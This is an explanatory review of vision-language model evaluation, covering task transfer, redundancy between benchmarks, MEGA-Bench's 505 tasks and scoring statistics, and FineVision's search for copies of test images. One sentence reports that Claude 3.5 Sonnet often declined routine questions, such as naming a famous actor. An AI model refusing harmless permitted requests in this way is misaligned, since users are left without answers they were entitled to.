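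In *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2025) built a transfer matrix for a newer model, Qwen-2.5-VL, at 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They used 13 tasks from BLINK, a test of visual perception, and repeated each run with four random seeds. They scored transfer as the change in accuracy divided by the gap between the untuned model's accuracy and a ceiling, normally 100%. A rise from 40% to 55% counts as 15/60, or 0.25, regardless of the results from other source tasks. This makes tasks easier to compare, although a small loss near the ceiling still produces a large negative number.

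The names of the tasks did not predict transfer well. Tuning on semantic correspondence, which means matching the same part on two objects, helped other tasks more than average at all three model sizes. Tuning on functional correspondence, where the matching parts serve the same purpose, did more harm than average, most clearly in the two smaller models.

Transfer also depended on the size of the model. In the 32-billion-parameter version, Sachdeva and colleagues found a group of nine tasks in which tuning on any one helped all the others. The largest such groups in the smaller versions had three or four tasks. Whether two tasks are related can therefore depend on the model. Nearly all the tests were multiple choice, which removes most differences in answer length, but practice with that format could account for some of the shared gains.

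### Do benchmarks rank models differently?

Transfer matrices take a lot of compute, because each row requires tuning and testing another copy of the model. Another method needs less compute because it uses existing scores. If two benchmarks rank many models in nearly the same order, the second adds little to a comparison of those models.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks*, applied this idea to more than 100 models and over 20 benchmarks. One of their main measures is Spearman's rank correlation:

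ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models. If two benchmarks rank four models in the same order except that the top two are swapped, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. The value of ρ ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested how many questions a benchmark needs by drawing random subsets from 18 benchmarks, 100 times for each size, and comparing the resulting model rankings with those from the full sets. On average, half the questions were enough for a correlation above 0.95. Predicting the models' scores with similar reliability required over 90% of the questions. For RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, nearly 80% were needed to preserve the ranking of the 50 best models. Some agreement is automatic because the full set includes the questions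 in the subset.

A stable ranking also doesn't show that the questions are good. *DatBench* (2026), from DatologyAI, warns that even a random subset can preserve a ranking when many of its questions don't separate strong models from weak ones.

The correlations between abilities also depend on which models are compared. Among the 50 models with the lowest scores on MMBench, most pairs of the abilities it tests had correlations above 0.6. Among the top 50, the correlations were clearly lower, and recognising celebrities was largely independent of the other abilities. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak models tend to improve at everything together, while strong ones differ in what they are good at. Two abilities could therefore look like one in a study of weak models.

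Scores on benchmarks that share a subject don't always correlate strongly. Zhang and colleagues compared four mathematics benchmarks using 37 models. MathVerse and MathVision correlated strongly with the others, but MathVista did not. Between 30% and 40% of MathVista's questions fall outside traditional mathematics, including general questions about pictures. Removing the general questions significantly raised MathVista's correlation with the other three.

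Conversely, benchmarks with very different content can rank models alike. In *Resampling Benchmark for Efficient Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Suzuki and Ozawa (2025) trained a simple classifier to tell which benchmark a question came from. It was right 79% of the time for 16 multiple-choice benchmarks and 99% for 11 free-answer ones, compared with about 6% and 9% for guessing. Yet when they selected 1% of the questions from 26 benchmarks, choosing ones as unlike each other as possible, the resulting ranking of 27 models had a correlation above 0.96 with the models' average ranking on the full benchmarks. MMStar, MMBench and SEED-Bench, which each cover many topics, were among the individual benchmarks whose rankings were closest to that average.

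Answer format still matters for newer models. In *DatBench*, average accuracy on AI2D's questions about diagrams fell from 77.6% to 40.5% when the models had to write their answers instead of choosing them. Guessing explains only part of the difference, because models that knew 40.5% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score about 55%. The options must have helped in other ways, for example by letting a model eliminate wrong answers or recognise one it could not produce.

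### Counting one ability twice

Related benchmarks become a problem when researchers average their scores. Suppose a suite has 12 tests, two of which measure pointing at places in a picture. Model A scores 70 on both pointing tests and 50 on the other ten, and model B scores 50 on both pointing tests and 53 on the rest. A has the higher average, 53.3 to 52.5. If the two pointing tests count as one, B leads by 52.7 to 51.8.

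Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026), in *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, found this effect in real rankings. They collected the scores of 51 models on 12 benchmarks for physical AI, which covers robots and reasoning about physical space. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench ranked the models in almost the same order (ρ = 0.876), as did the pointing tests Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench (ρ = 0.860). When they merged each pair into one column, 22 of the 51 models moved by three or more places. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 dropped eight places, and GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing, rose nine.

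The two pointing tests make up 17% of the average, since all 12 benchmarks have equal weight. Their influence on the ranking is probably greater, because their scores vary more than those on any other benchmark. Their standard deviations are 18 and 20 points, compared with 6 for CV-Bench, and together make up 28% of the sum of all 12 standard deviations. Some models' ranks may also have changed because 48 of the 612 possible scores are missing and the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty.

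Merging the pairs is not automatically fairer, as Navasardyan and Davtyan point out. Someone choosing a model for a robot arm might want pointing to count double. But that should be a deliberate choice, and in most suites the weights depend on which datasets happened to exist. For example, three of the eight datasets behind InstructBLIP's average gain on unseen tasks consist of video questions.

Much of the agreement among the 12 benchmarks has little to do with physical space. Navasardyan and Davtyan estimated general ability from nine other benchmarks, including tests of document reading and graduate-level science. After they removed its influence, the average correlation between the physical benchmarks fell from 0.487 to 0.250, and the number of pairs above 0.5 fell from 34 to 6. The correlations for both interchangeable pairs stayed close to 0.8, so the benchmarks in each pair share something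 more specific than general ability.

### What "unrelated" can mean

Two tasks might be called unrelated if models good at one are no more likely to be good at the other. Few tasks are unrelated by this measure, because better models tend to be better at most things. Controlling for general ability gives a more useful answer, but a low correlation can still come from a noisy benchmark instead of a distinct ability.

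For a held-out test, it matters more whether training on one task improves the other. The effect can differ by direction. Tuning mPLUG-Owl on VQAv2 improved its captioning 41% as much as tuning it on COCO captions did, but tuning it on COCO captions left its free-answer score on VQAv2 at zero. Testing both answer formats helps to distinguish a missing ability from an unfamiliar style of reply.

One way to test whether the tasks differ is to compare a model trained on the full mix with a model trained on the single task that transfers best to the unseen task. If the full mix does clearly better on the unseen task, the variety of tasks has helped. If not, the unseen task may just be very similar to one training task. This test is more practical than defining unrelated tasks as those with no transfer between them, which would rule out generalisation to unrelated tasks from the start.

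GQA allows a rough version of this comparison, because Tiong and colleagues used BLIP-2 with the same language model as one version of InstructBLIP, and the untuned scores are almost identical. Tuning on VQAv2 alone raised BLIP-2's accuracy on GQA from 43.9% to 47.9%. Tuning with all of InstructBLIP's data and its modified adapter gave 48.4%. Nearly all of InstructBLIP's gain on this supposedly unseen task could therefore have come from one familiar dataset.

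## MEGA-Bench: testing hundreds of tasks when the training data are unknown

Dai and colleagues could withhold dialogue datasets from InstructBLIP because they assembled its instruction data themselves. Outsiders can't do that with today's leading models. *Vero* (Sarch, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that the strongest models depend on data their developers don't publish. Even Qwen3-VL, whose weights anyone can download, comes without its reinforcement learning datasets.

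Outsiders can still train such a model further and leave a task out of that last stage. Sarch and colleagues did this with Qwen3-VL-8B, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They trained it on six categories of task, then repeated the training without one of them, knowledge and recognition, which includes questions such as "What kind of bird is this?" Scores on that category's benchmarks rose by 1.8 points with the category in the training mix and by 1.9 without it. The gain without it may not reflect generalisation to a withheld task, because Qwen3-VL's earlier, undisclosed training almost certainly included many such questions.

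The alternative is a test-only suite, which anyone can run on a finished model. It measures how many kinds of task the model can do, however it learned them. Nobody outside the developer knows which of the tasks the model trained on, and it may have trained on all of them, so even a high score on 500 tasks can't establish how well it does on tasks it never trained on.

### Collecting 505 tasks

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) built MEGA-Bench to replace the long lists of benchmarks that developers were running, such as the 27 used for Qwen2-VL. They considered these lists expensive, repetitive and too dependent on multiple-choice questions. MEGA-Bench has 505 tasks, about three times as many as the next largest suite they compared it with.

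MEGA-Bench started from a tree of applications, such as planning and information extraction, and its organisers divided the branches among 16 annotators with experience of language models. Each annotator first wrote 20 tasks. The organisers then looked for gaps in the tree and asked each person for at least 30 more. Those quotas would give at least 800 tasks, more than the benchmark contains, so the organisers either discarded many or didn't hold everyone to the quotas.

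Each MEGA-Bench task consists of a shared instruction and a set of items. Each item has its own question and reference answer, and usually one or more pictures or a video. Tasks were required to have at least 15 items, with exceptions where material was scarce. The benchmark has 8,186 items in total, or about 16 per task.

During construction, Chen and colleagues ran the tasks on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the three models averaged nearly full marks on a task, the annotator had to revise it. When they averaged nearly zero, a reviewer checked the task for mistakes and removed it if it was faulty. This makes the suite better at telling models apart, but a score of 54% doesn't mean that a model could do 54% of everyday image tasks, because the annotators reworked the easiest ones.

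The number of tasks also overstates their variety, as in Vision-Flan. Thirteen tasks are about the layout of different apps, such as YouTube and Excel. Five use scooter manuals, each in a different language.

### Scoring many kinds of answer

Only 85 of the tasks are multiple choice. The others require numbers, exact words, code, coordinates, structured lists or free text, because Chen and colleagues wanted to test whether models can produce an answer, not just recognise one.

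This variety required 45 scoring methods, each giving a score between 0 and 1. In one chess task, the model lists legal moves and is scored with the Jaccard index, which is the number of moves in both the model's list and the correct list divided by the number in either. If ten moves are legal and the model lists eight, six of them legal, it scores 6/12, or 0.5. Programming tasks are scored by running the model's code on test cases. Seventeen of the methods are used for only one task each, while plain exact match is used for 198.

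Chen and colleagues checked the rule-based scoring methods by feeding in the reference answers and confirming that these received full marks on every task. This check catches broken scoring code, but it doesn't show that the rules accept other correct answers.

Rules score 440 tasks, called the Core set. For the other 65, GPT-4o grades each reply from 1 to 10 using criteria written for that task. The overall score is

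overall = (440 × Core average + 65 × open-ended average) / 505

The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 52.59 on the Core set and 65.63 on the open-ended set, for an overall score of 54.27. Every task counts equally towards that score, whether it has 10 items or 30. Perception, with 145 tasks, therefore makes up 29% of the total, and mathematics, with 33 tasks, makes up 7%. Chen and colleagues based these proportions on their impression of how people use the models.

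The MEGA-Bench paper uses the better of two results on the Core set, one with a request to reason step by step and one without. The *MEGA-Bench Leaderboard*, maintained by TIGER-Lab, the research group behind the suite, uses only the step-by-step result, which lowers Qwen2-VL-72B's overall score from 47.7 to 46.8.

Each prompt includes one solved example, mainly to show the required form of the answer, so the suite doesn't test whether a model can do a task from a description alone. Even with the example, some models struggled to answer in the required form. Llama-3.2-11B's Core score rose from 10.0 to 16.0 with the step-by-step prompt, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to that prompt's additional formatting instructions.

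### Results by application and format

The table shows scores from the original paper for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other models of that year.

| Application | Tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 145 | 55.6 | 55.1 | 43.6 | 53.6 |
| Knowledge | 97 | 56.6 | 61.4 | 54.0 | 51.7 |
| Planning | 78 | 39.9 | 33.2 | 24.2 | 31.2 |
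| Information extraction | 72 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| Mathematics | 33 | 47.6 | 44.0 | 32.9 | 31.2 |
| Coding | 31 | 51.7 | 50.3 | 34.6 | 43.7 |
| Science | 29 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 35.5 | 44.9 |
| Judging quality (of generated images, for example) | 20 | 61.2 | 61.0 | 51.8 | 49.7 |
| **All** | **505** | **54.3** | **54.2** | **43.1** | **47.7** |

Claude and GPT-4o are almost level overall but have different strengths. Claude scores lower on knowledge partly because it often declined to answer routine questions, such as the name of a famous actor, and a refusal scores the same as not knowing the answer.

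The same results look different when sorted by the form of the input and output:

| Format | Tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Input:* photographs | 143 | 54.3 | 56.1 | 46.5 | 49.8 |
| diagrams and charts | 101 | 55.6 | 50.0 | 38.9 | 42.1 |
| screenshots of software | 93 | 60.5 | 60.8 | 47.2 | 54.0 |
| documents and images of text | 82 | 48.9 | 49.1 | 36.2 | 42.9 |
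| videos | 43 | 49.5 | 53.2 | 45.5 | 49.9 |
| art and creative content | 32 | 55.6 | 56.4 | 47.6 | 50.8 |
| 3D models and aerial images | 11 | 44.2 | 47.8 | 29.4 | 36.2 |
| *Output:* structured | 110 | 50.7 | 48.0 | 39.1 | 45.0 |
| text in a set format | 98 | 51.9 | 53.9 | 41.2 | 44.7 |
| multiple choice | 85 | 57.8 | 54.5 | 39.9 | 52.0 |
| exact text | 83 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 44.2 | 51.0 |
| open-ended | 80 | 62.4 | 62.7 | 57.1 | 51.6 |
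| number | 49 | 48.2 | 44.6 | 36.3 | 40.3 |

Qwen2-VL-72B beats GPT-4o mini by 12 points on multiple-choice tasks but trails by more than five on open-ended tasks, so a suite with only one of these formats would have given a misleading comparison. Format may not be the only reason, since the two groups contain different tasks. A version of GPT-4o also scores the replies to most of the open-ended tasks and may favour those from a related model.

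Some low scores reflect the kinds of input a model can handle. NVLM-72B scored 36.8 on tasks with a single image and 0.0 on those with six or more images or a video. LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 44.5 on videos but only 23.4 on screenshots, probably because it reads text poorly.

### Classification, captioning and dialogue

Earlier suites compared classification, captioning, question answering and dialogue, but these four tasks are hard to pick out in MEGA-Bench's results. The suite has 22 visual recognition tasks, the closest to classification, and 15 captioning tasks, ten of which set formal constraints such as length. Chen and colleagues publish no separate average for either group. Question answering appears throughout the suite. Dialogue is nearly absent because each item has one question and one answer. One task uses pictures from Das and colleagues' dialogue dataset, but it is multiple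 choice.

The breakdown by skill is the nearest substitute. GPT-4o scored 56.3 on tasks involving object recognition, 61.6 on those involving understanding or writing language, 39.4 on spatial and temporal reasoning and 22.9 on planning and decision-making. Most tasks need several skills, so these groups overlap.

GPT-4o's scores of 62.7 for open-ended answers and 54.5 for choosing among options are not directly comparable, because a judge can give partial credit for a mediocre reply, while exact match gives none. Idefics3-8B, which came last overall, scored at most 11.1 on the Core set but 32.1 on the tasks that GPT-4o graded. Comparing two models on the same group of tasks is safer than comparing one model's scores on two groups.

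As with Vision-Flan, training on short answers isn't enough for dialogue. Sarch and colleagues found that they had to include open-ended tasks in reinforcement learning to preserve a model's ability to chat about images.

### How much 15 items can show

Suppose a model would get a share *p* of all possible items of some task right. Its score on *n* randomly chosen items has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

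With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 15, the standard error is 0.129, or about 13 percentage points. 96% of the time, the model would get between 4 and 11 items right (27% to 73%). Partial credit can reduce the standard error but not increase it.

Comparing two models on one task is hardly more informative, even though both answer the same items. Only the items that exactly one model gets right can show which is better. If there are five such items and model A gets all five right, two equally good models would produce a result at least this lopsided with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%. With six items, the probability is 3%. Under the usual 5% significance threshold, A therefore has to lead by at least six items out of 15, or 40 percentage points.

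Averaging over many tasks greatly reduces the error. The next table uses the item counts that Chen and colleagues list. Its estimates assume that scores are near 50%, where the error is largest, that tasks in a group have similar numbers of items, and that the two models' errors are independent.

| What the score covers | Items | Standard error of one score | Gap needed between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
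| One task | 15 | 12.9 points | 36 points |
| 3D models and aerial images | 169 | 3.8 | 10.7 |
| Mathematics | 547 | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| Planning | 1,239 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| Perception | 2,313 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| All tasks | 8,186 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The gaps in the last column are probably somewhat too large, since two models tend to fail on the same hard items.

By this standard, Claude's overall lead of 0.06 points over GPT-4o is too small to be meaningful, but GPT-4o's lead of 6.5 points over Qwen2-VL-72B is large enough. So are Claude's lead in planning (6.7 points) and GPT-4o's leads in knowledge (4.8) and information extraction (4.7). Chen and colleagues also write that Claude excels in mathematics, but its lead over GPT-4o there is only 3.6 points.

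Chen and colleagues studied how the number of items per task affects scores by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from a model's own responses. They drew between 3 and 15 responses per task, 10,000 times for each number, and found that the spread of the average over the whole Core set narrowed little beyond seven. This doesn't show that seven items, or even 15, are enough for a single task.

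These calculations all treat the list of tasks as fixed. A claim about planning in general also has to account for which planning tasks were chosen, and 31 of the 78 come from two families, operating software and symbolic planning. For the whole suite, if the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average gap is 25/√505, or 1.1 points. The overall lead then has to be about 2.2 points, or two standard errors, instead of 1.5. Families of similar tasks would raise that threshold further.

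These limits matter when researchers use the suite to check whether tuning has side effects. *Unlocking Zero-Shot Geospatial Reasoning via Indirect Rewards* compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B with three versions tuned for geography. On commonsense and social reasoning, the original scored 46.8 and the tuned versions scored between 45.4 and 49.1. On specialised knowledge, the original scored 36.2 and the tuned versions between 33.6 and 35.2. To be distinguishable from chance, a gap would have to be about 4.7 points on the first skill, which has 855 items, and 3.7 points on the second, which has 1,387. The results rule out a collapse in either skill, but they can't show whether the small losses are real.

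### Scores for newer models

TIGER-Lab reported in April 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than earlier models on all dimensions of *MEGA-Bench*. The leaderboard was already falling behind new model releases by September 2025, when the latest addition to its result files was GLM-4.1V-Thinking.

Later results mostly concern small open models. In *Credit Where It's Due*, Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen2.5-VL with AT-RL, a method that gives more weight to the parts of an answer that draw most on the image. In Wizwand's *Real World Visual Reasoning on MEGA*, a list of scores dated February 2026, the 32-billion-parameter version rises from 48.9 to 53.0 with AT-RL and to 52.3 with a rival method. The gain of about four points is large enough to take seriously, but the 0.7-point difference between the methods is not. Gemini 2.0 Flash leads the list with 54.7, and no frontier model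 from 2026 is on it. GPT-4o's 52.7 matches its Core score in the original paper, so these figures probably leave out the open-ended tasks.

Sarch and colleagues tested newer models on VeroEval, a different suite that pools 30 existing benchmarks in six categories, including one for captioning and instruction following. Their best model, a tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 74.4, beating the original by 2.9 points overall and on 25 of the 30 benchmarks. This average can't be compared with the 54.3 on MEGA-Bench because the tasks and scoring are different.

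### New questions and recycled ones

Most broad suites reuse public data. MMT-Bench has 162 subtasks, all multiple choice and all taken from existing datasets. Chen and colleagues note that most of these subtasks test perception. VHELM, from Stanford, also pools existing datasets, but it covers bias, toxicity and safety as well as perception and knowledge.

Programs such as lmms-eval and VLMEvalKit can do much of the pooling by running a model on many existing benchmarks through one interface. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) uses lmms-eval to test 30 models from ten families with the same rule for generating answers. Hugging Face's *Open VLM Leaderboard* collects results from VLMEvalKit. Shared software removes many accidental differences between evaluations, such as which of VQA's four test portions someone used, but it doesn't remove test questions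 that were in a model's training data.

Old public questions are especially at risk of ending up in training data. Stanford AIMS's *MMBench V1.1 recorded answers* publishes the benchmark's questions and images together with the replies of 251 models, and marks the benchmark as saturated. A developer collecting data from the web could pick up all of this by accident.

MEGA-Bench is only partly protected against overlap with a model's training data. Annotators wrote some tasks from scratch, with pictures from the web or from simulators. For others, they wrote new questions about pictures from existing datasets. This rules out memorised answers, but a model may still have seen the pictures in training. Annotators also converted some datasets directly, including one for visual entailment, a task that MultiInstruct had withheld from training. Reviewers limited how many of these converted tasks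 they accepted.

The questions were new only until TIGER-Lab put the data and code online on 18 October 2024. Any model trained after that date may have seen the whole suite. Gemini 2.5 Pro's improvement could in principle include some memorised answers, and its score alone can't show whether it does.

In *Annual Report on the Image Understanding Capabilities of Large Multimodal Models (2026)*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 28 models on new questions. HKU Business School (2026) describes more than 300 questions, written by hand so that models would have to look at the picture instead of relying on memory. The pictures came from the internet and professional sources, so some may have been in the training data. Writing questions by hand also limits their number. With 300 questions, two models scoring near 50% would have to differ by about eight percentage points for the gap to be statistically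 significant.

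## FineVision: searching a pooled dataset for copies of test images

Outsiders can't check whether Gemini 2.5 Pro trained on MEGA-Bench's questions, but they can search public training data. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) searched a collection they had assembled, with 24.3 million samples and 17.3 million images. About 1% of the images matched an image in one of 66 test sets.

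FineVision, from Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and Stanford, merges over 200 public sources into 185 subsets. Some are themselves task suites or instruction sets, such as LLaVA's GPT-4-written instructions and a filtered part of Vision-Flan. At least six of the 13 datasets that Dai and colleagues used to test InstructBLIP now supply training data: VizWiz, ScienceQA, TextVQA, VSR, IconQA and HatefulMemes.

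Wiedmann and colleagues evaluated their own models on 11 benchmarks. Six of these (AI2D, ChartQA, DocVQA, InfoVQA, ScienceQA and TextVQA) are held-in datasets, meaning that they also have subsets in FineVision. The questions in a held-in test should still be new to the model, so it is important to know whether the training data contains test images.

### Turning records into conversations

Every FineVision sample contains the images, a list of alternating user and assistant turns, the name of the source, and extra information such as quality ratings. For each source, the FineVision team had Claude study the annotations, plan the conversion and write a script. A person then reviewed the script and checked a random sample of its output.

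The conversion depends on the type of task:

- **Captioning:** the original caption becomes the answer to a randomly chosen request, such as "Describe this image".
- **Classification:** the label becomes the answer to a question. If the source also describes the picture, the answer includes an explanation.
- **Question answering:** questions about one image form a single conversation. VQAv2's 443,757 questions became 82,772 conversations, with about five questions each. Multiple-choice prompts list the options, and the answer gives both the choice and a reason.
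- **Spatial relations:** a note such as "cat left of dog" becomes a yes/no question.

Varying the wording should make a model less dependent on one instruction. That dependence was a serious weakness of OFA in MultiInstruct. Varied wording also makes leaks harder to find by comparing text, because the same record can appear in two subsets with different wording, though usually with the same picture.

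### Comparing image fingerprints

Exact copies of a file are easy to find, but a test photograph may reappear at another size, slightly cropped or a little brighter. Wiedmann and colleagues therefore used SSCD (self-supervised copy detection), a neural network trained to recognise copies. It converts each picture into a list of numbers, and two lists should be similar only if their pictures are copies.

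The search has four steps:

1. Compute a fingerprint for every image in the 66 test sets, which come from the evaluation program lmms-eval.
2. Compute a fingerprint for every training image.
3. Compare each training image with all the test images and keep the highest similarity.
4. Flag the training image if that similarity is at least 0.95.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two fingerprints *a* and *b*:

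similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … ) / (length of a × length of b)

Real fingerprints contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The fingerprints (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their similarity is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, which is just high enough to be flagged. Identical fingerprints have a similarity of 1.

The group also looked for duplicates within FineVision. They found three versions of AI2D that were circulating online and merged them into one subset.

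### What the search catches and misses

Wiedmann and colleagues illustrate the threshold with three cases. It catches slightly cropped or brightened photographs. It also flags charts that share a template but show different numbers, which are false alarms because the answers differ. It misses some copies of hand drawings, whose similarity falls just below 0.95. An earlier web post, Hugging Face's *FineVision* (2025), adds that false alarms outnumber misses at this threshold, which the group preferred to having more misses than false alarms.

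In their study of leaks in visual datasets, Ramos and colleagues tested how well a similar method, using fingerprints from CLIP, finds altered copies. They rotated, cropped, blurred or recoloured 5,000 photographs from Flickr30k, then searched for the originals among all 31,783 in the dataset. At a threshold of 0.95, the search found every unaltered copy but only 16% of the altered ones. FineVision's search probably missed fewer, because SSCD is designed for finding copies and some of the alterations in the test were drastic, such as inverting all the colours. Still, a dataset with a low measured overlap rate could contain many altered copies.

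Lowering the threshold would catch more copies but also produce more false alarms, which add up quickly in a large collection. At a threshold of 0.95, Ramos and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of at most 2.08 × 10⁻⁷, apparently per pair of images. At that rate, comparing one test image with the 407 million images in LAION would produce about 85 false alarms. The search of LAION flagged no more than about a tenth of any test set, so the true rate there must be far lower. Photographs within one collection like Flickr30k probably resemble each other more than random pairs from the web do, so a threshold that works in one collection needs checking in another.

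FineVision's search also ignores text, so it can't distinguish a training sample that contains a test question and its answer from one with a new question about the same image. Nor can it find a test question that appears without its image. FineVision has 16 text-only subsets, with 8.4 million samples in total, so the search could not check about a third of the collection.

A model trained on FineVision has probably seen most of the photographs in POPE. POPE's pictures come from COCO's 2014 validation set, and Ramos and colleagues point out that most of that set is also in COCO's 2017 training set. One of FineVision's captioning subsets, coco_colors, has 118,287 images, exactly the size of that training set. However, coco_colors pairs its images with captions, not with POPE's questions about which objects are present.

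### Overlap rates and lost points

Wiedmann and colleagues ran the same search on three earlier pooled datasets: The Cauldron, LLaVA-OneVision's training data and Cambrian-7M. They trained a model with 460 million parameters on each dataset, with and without the flagged images, and compared the average scores on the 11 benchmarks. The table gives the drop in average score, in points, as reported in the paper and in Hugging Face's earlier post, whose figures differ somewhat. The number of flagged images is the flagged share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

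| Training data | Images | Share flagged | Images flagged | Drop in score (paper) | Drop (earlier post) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cauldron | 2.0 million | 3.05% | about 61,000 | 2.8 | 2.39 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 million | 2.15% | about 54,000 | 2.7 | 2.72 |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 million | 2.29% | about 124,000 | 3.7 | 2.78 |
| FineVision | 17.3 million | 1.02% | about 176,000 | 1.6 | 1.45 |

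FineVision has the lowest share of flagged images but the largest number of them. Adding unrelated images to a dataset lowers the share without removing any copies, and FineVision includes several million document pages and computer-generated charts, formulas and texts. A heatmap in the paper shows that the matches are concentrated in a few subsets and benchmarks.

Overlap doesn't explain FineVision's advantage over the other datasets. Before the overlap was removed, the FineVision model led the Cambrian model by 5.1 points. The Cambrian model lost more from the removal, so the lead grew to about 7.2 points.

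It is less clear why the scores fell. Removing 1% to 3% of a dataset at random would probably make little difference, so the removed images must have been unusually useful for the benchmarks. The models may have memorised answers. But the removed data also included charts that only looked like test charts and new questions about test images, which are legitimate practice for the same kind of test. Removing images that resemble the test images but fall just below the similarity threshold would help separate the two explanations.

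Training length also complicates the comparison between datasets. Every training run had 20,000 steps, which is less than two passes through FineVision but many more through the much smaller Cauldron. Each leaked image therefore appeared more often in the Cauldron model's training, giving that model more opportunity to memorise it.

The drop also varies widely between benchmarks. According to Hugging Face's post, removing the flagged images lowered ScienceQA scores by 14.49% on average, but OCRBench scores by only 1.08%. If these figures use the same unit as the post's overall drops, ScienceQA alone accounts for 1.3 points (14.49/11) of an average drop of 2.3 points across the 11 benchmarks, or more than half.

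### The flagged images are still in the dataset

Wiedmann and colleagues released the FineVision dataset with all the images that matched benchmark test images still included, and removed them only for their experiment. They kept them because a match is "not a definitive indicator of a contaminated sample". Readers could easily assume otherwise from the abstract of *FineVision*, which mentions "decontamination against 66 public benchmarks".

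This is a fair description of the method, given the lookalike charts and the captions of POPE's photographs. But anyone who trains on the public version also trains on any real leaks the search found. Wiedmann and colleagues published their search program and the fingerprints of the test images, so users can repeat the search and remove the matches.

Some overlap comes from confusion over which part of a dataset is for testing. In *Different splits*, shubhamagarwal92 asked The Cauldron's makers whether they would also provide the validation and test parts of its sources. They declined, partly to avoid encouraging contamination. Yet The Cauldron contains validation data from ST-VQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, and FineVision inherited that data.

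giffmana, in *Example counts not matching official splits*, discovered this by counting. ST-VQA has no official validation part, so researchers generally follow a division from a 2020 paper, with 17,028 examples for training and 1,893 for validation. FineVision has 17,247, more than the whole training part. The Cauldron's makers had started from the full official training set and left out only the questions with more than one answer.

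At least 17,247 − 17,028 = 219 of the validation examples must therefore be in FineVision. The true number is probably much higher. If the omitted examples were spread evenly, FineVision would contain 91% of the validation examples (17,247 / 18,921), or about 1,700 of the 1,893. These come with their questions and answers, so that validation part can't fairly test a model trained on either collection.

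### Overlap between older datasets

The rates for FineVision are shares of the training data, whereas Ramos and colleagues measured shares of the test data, which better indicate how far a score could be off. They examined 20 splits (training, validation or test parts) of seven datasets: COCO, Flickr30k, ImageNet, OpenImages, TextCaps, LAION and Google's Conceptual Captions. They counted two images as identical at a similarity of 0.98 or more and as near-identical between 0.95 and 0.98.

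| Source of test images | Near-identical image in another part of the same dataset | Identical or near-identical image in LAION |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.8–2.0% | 4.64% |
| COCO | 1.4–3.0% | 4.59% |
| OpenImages | 1.4% | 10.67% |
| TextCaps | 0.7% | 9.60% |
| Flickr30k | not measured | 1.81% |

ImageNet's training set also contained identical copies of about 1.5% of its validation and test images. This overlap is surprising because a dataset's creators control how they split it. Some overlap is almost inevitable for LAION, since LAION and many benchmarks both took their images from the web.

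The overlap found depends on the method. Ramos and colleagues cite two earlier searches. OpenCLIP's developers found that 1% to 5% of their test data overlapped with LAION, while CLIP's developers, using their own detector and different training data, found up to 21.5% overlap. Near-identical images also aren't always copies, since many of these pairs are separate photographs of the same person or object in different poses.

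### Do models score higher on leaked images?

To measure the effect on scores, Ramos and colleagues compared models' results on flagged test images with their results on the rest. They ran three tests:

- **Classification without ImageNet training:** OpenCLIP, which matches pictures with text, had trained on LAION. It had to choose the right label for ImageNet's validation images.
- **Classification with ImageNet training:** ResNet50, an ordinary image classifier, had trained on ImageNet's own training part.
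- **Retrieval:** OpenCLIP had to find the caption of a Flickr30k photograph among 31,783 captions. The score is the share of photographs for which the right caption came first.

| Test | Identical image in training | No identical image | Near-identical image in training | No near-identical image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, classification | 60.2% | 54.2% | 67.7% | 53.5% |
| ResNet50, classification | 30.2% | 81.2% | 62.4% | 81.0% |
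| OpenCLIP, retrieval | 45.6% | 36.0% | 34.9% | 33.1% |

Ramos and colleagues conclude from the first test that OpenCLIP benefited from seeing the images in training. With 2,281 pictures, the 14-point gap for near-identical images is too large to be chance. But if memorising copies were the cause, the gap for identical images should be at least as large, and it is only six points. (With just 271 identical images, the standard error is about three points.) Another explanation is that pictures with many lookalikes on the web tend to show common products or famous places, which are easier to recognise.

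The effect on the total score is small. OpenCLIP scored 54.18% on all 50,000 images and 53.54% without the near-identical ones. This 0.64-point difference could change the order of two closely matched models, but it doesn't make a weak model look strong.

ResNet50 did far worse on the leaked images because many had conflicting labels in the training and validation parts. Of the 789 identical images, 778 had conflicting labels. ResNet50 got 29% of these right, and all 11 of those whose labels agreed. For near-identical images, it scored 96% when the labels agreed and 31% when they didn't. The low scores suggest that it often repeated the training label. Many of the pictures with conflicting labels are probably ambiguous, for example because they show two objects, but a model equally likely to give either label should be right about half the time. Removing the identical images raised overall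 accuracy from 80.4% to 81.2%.

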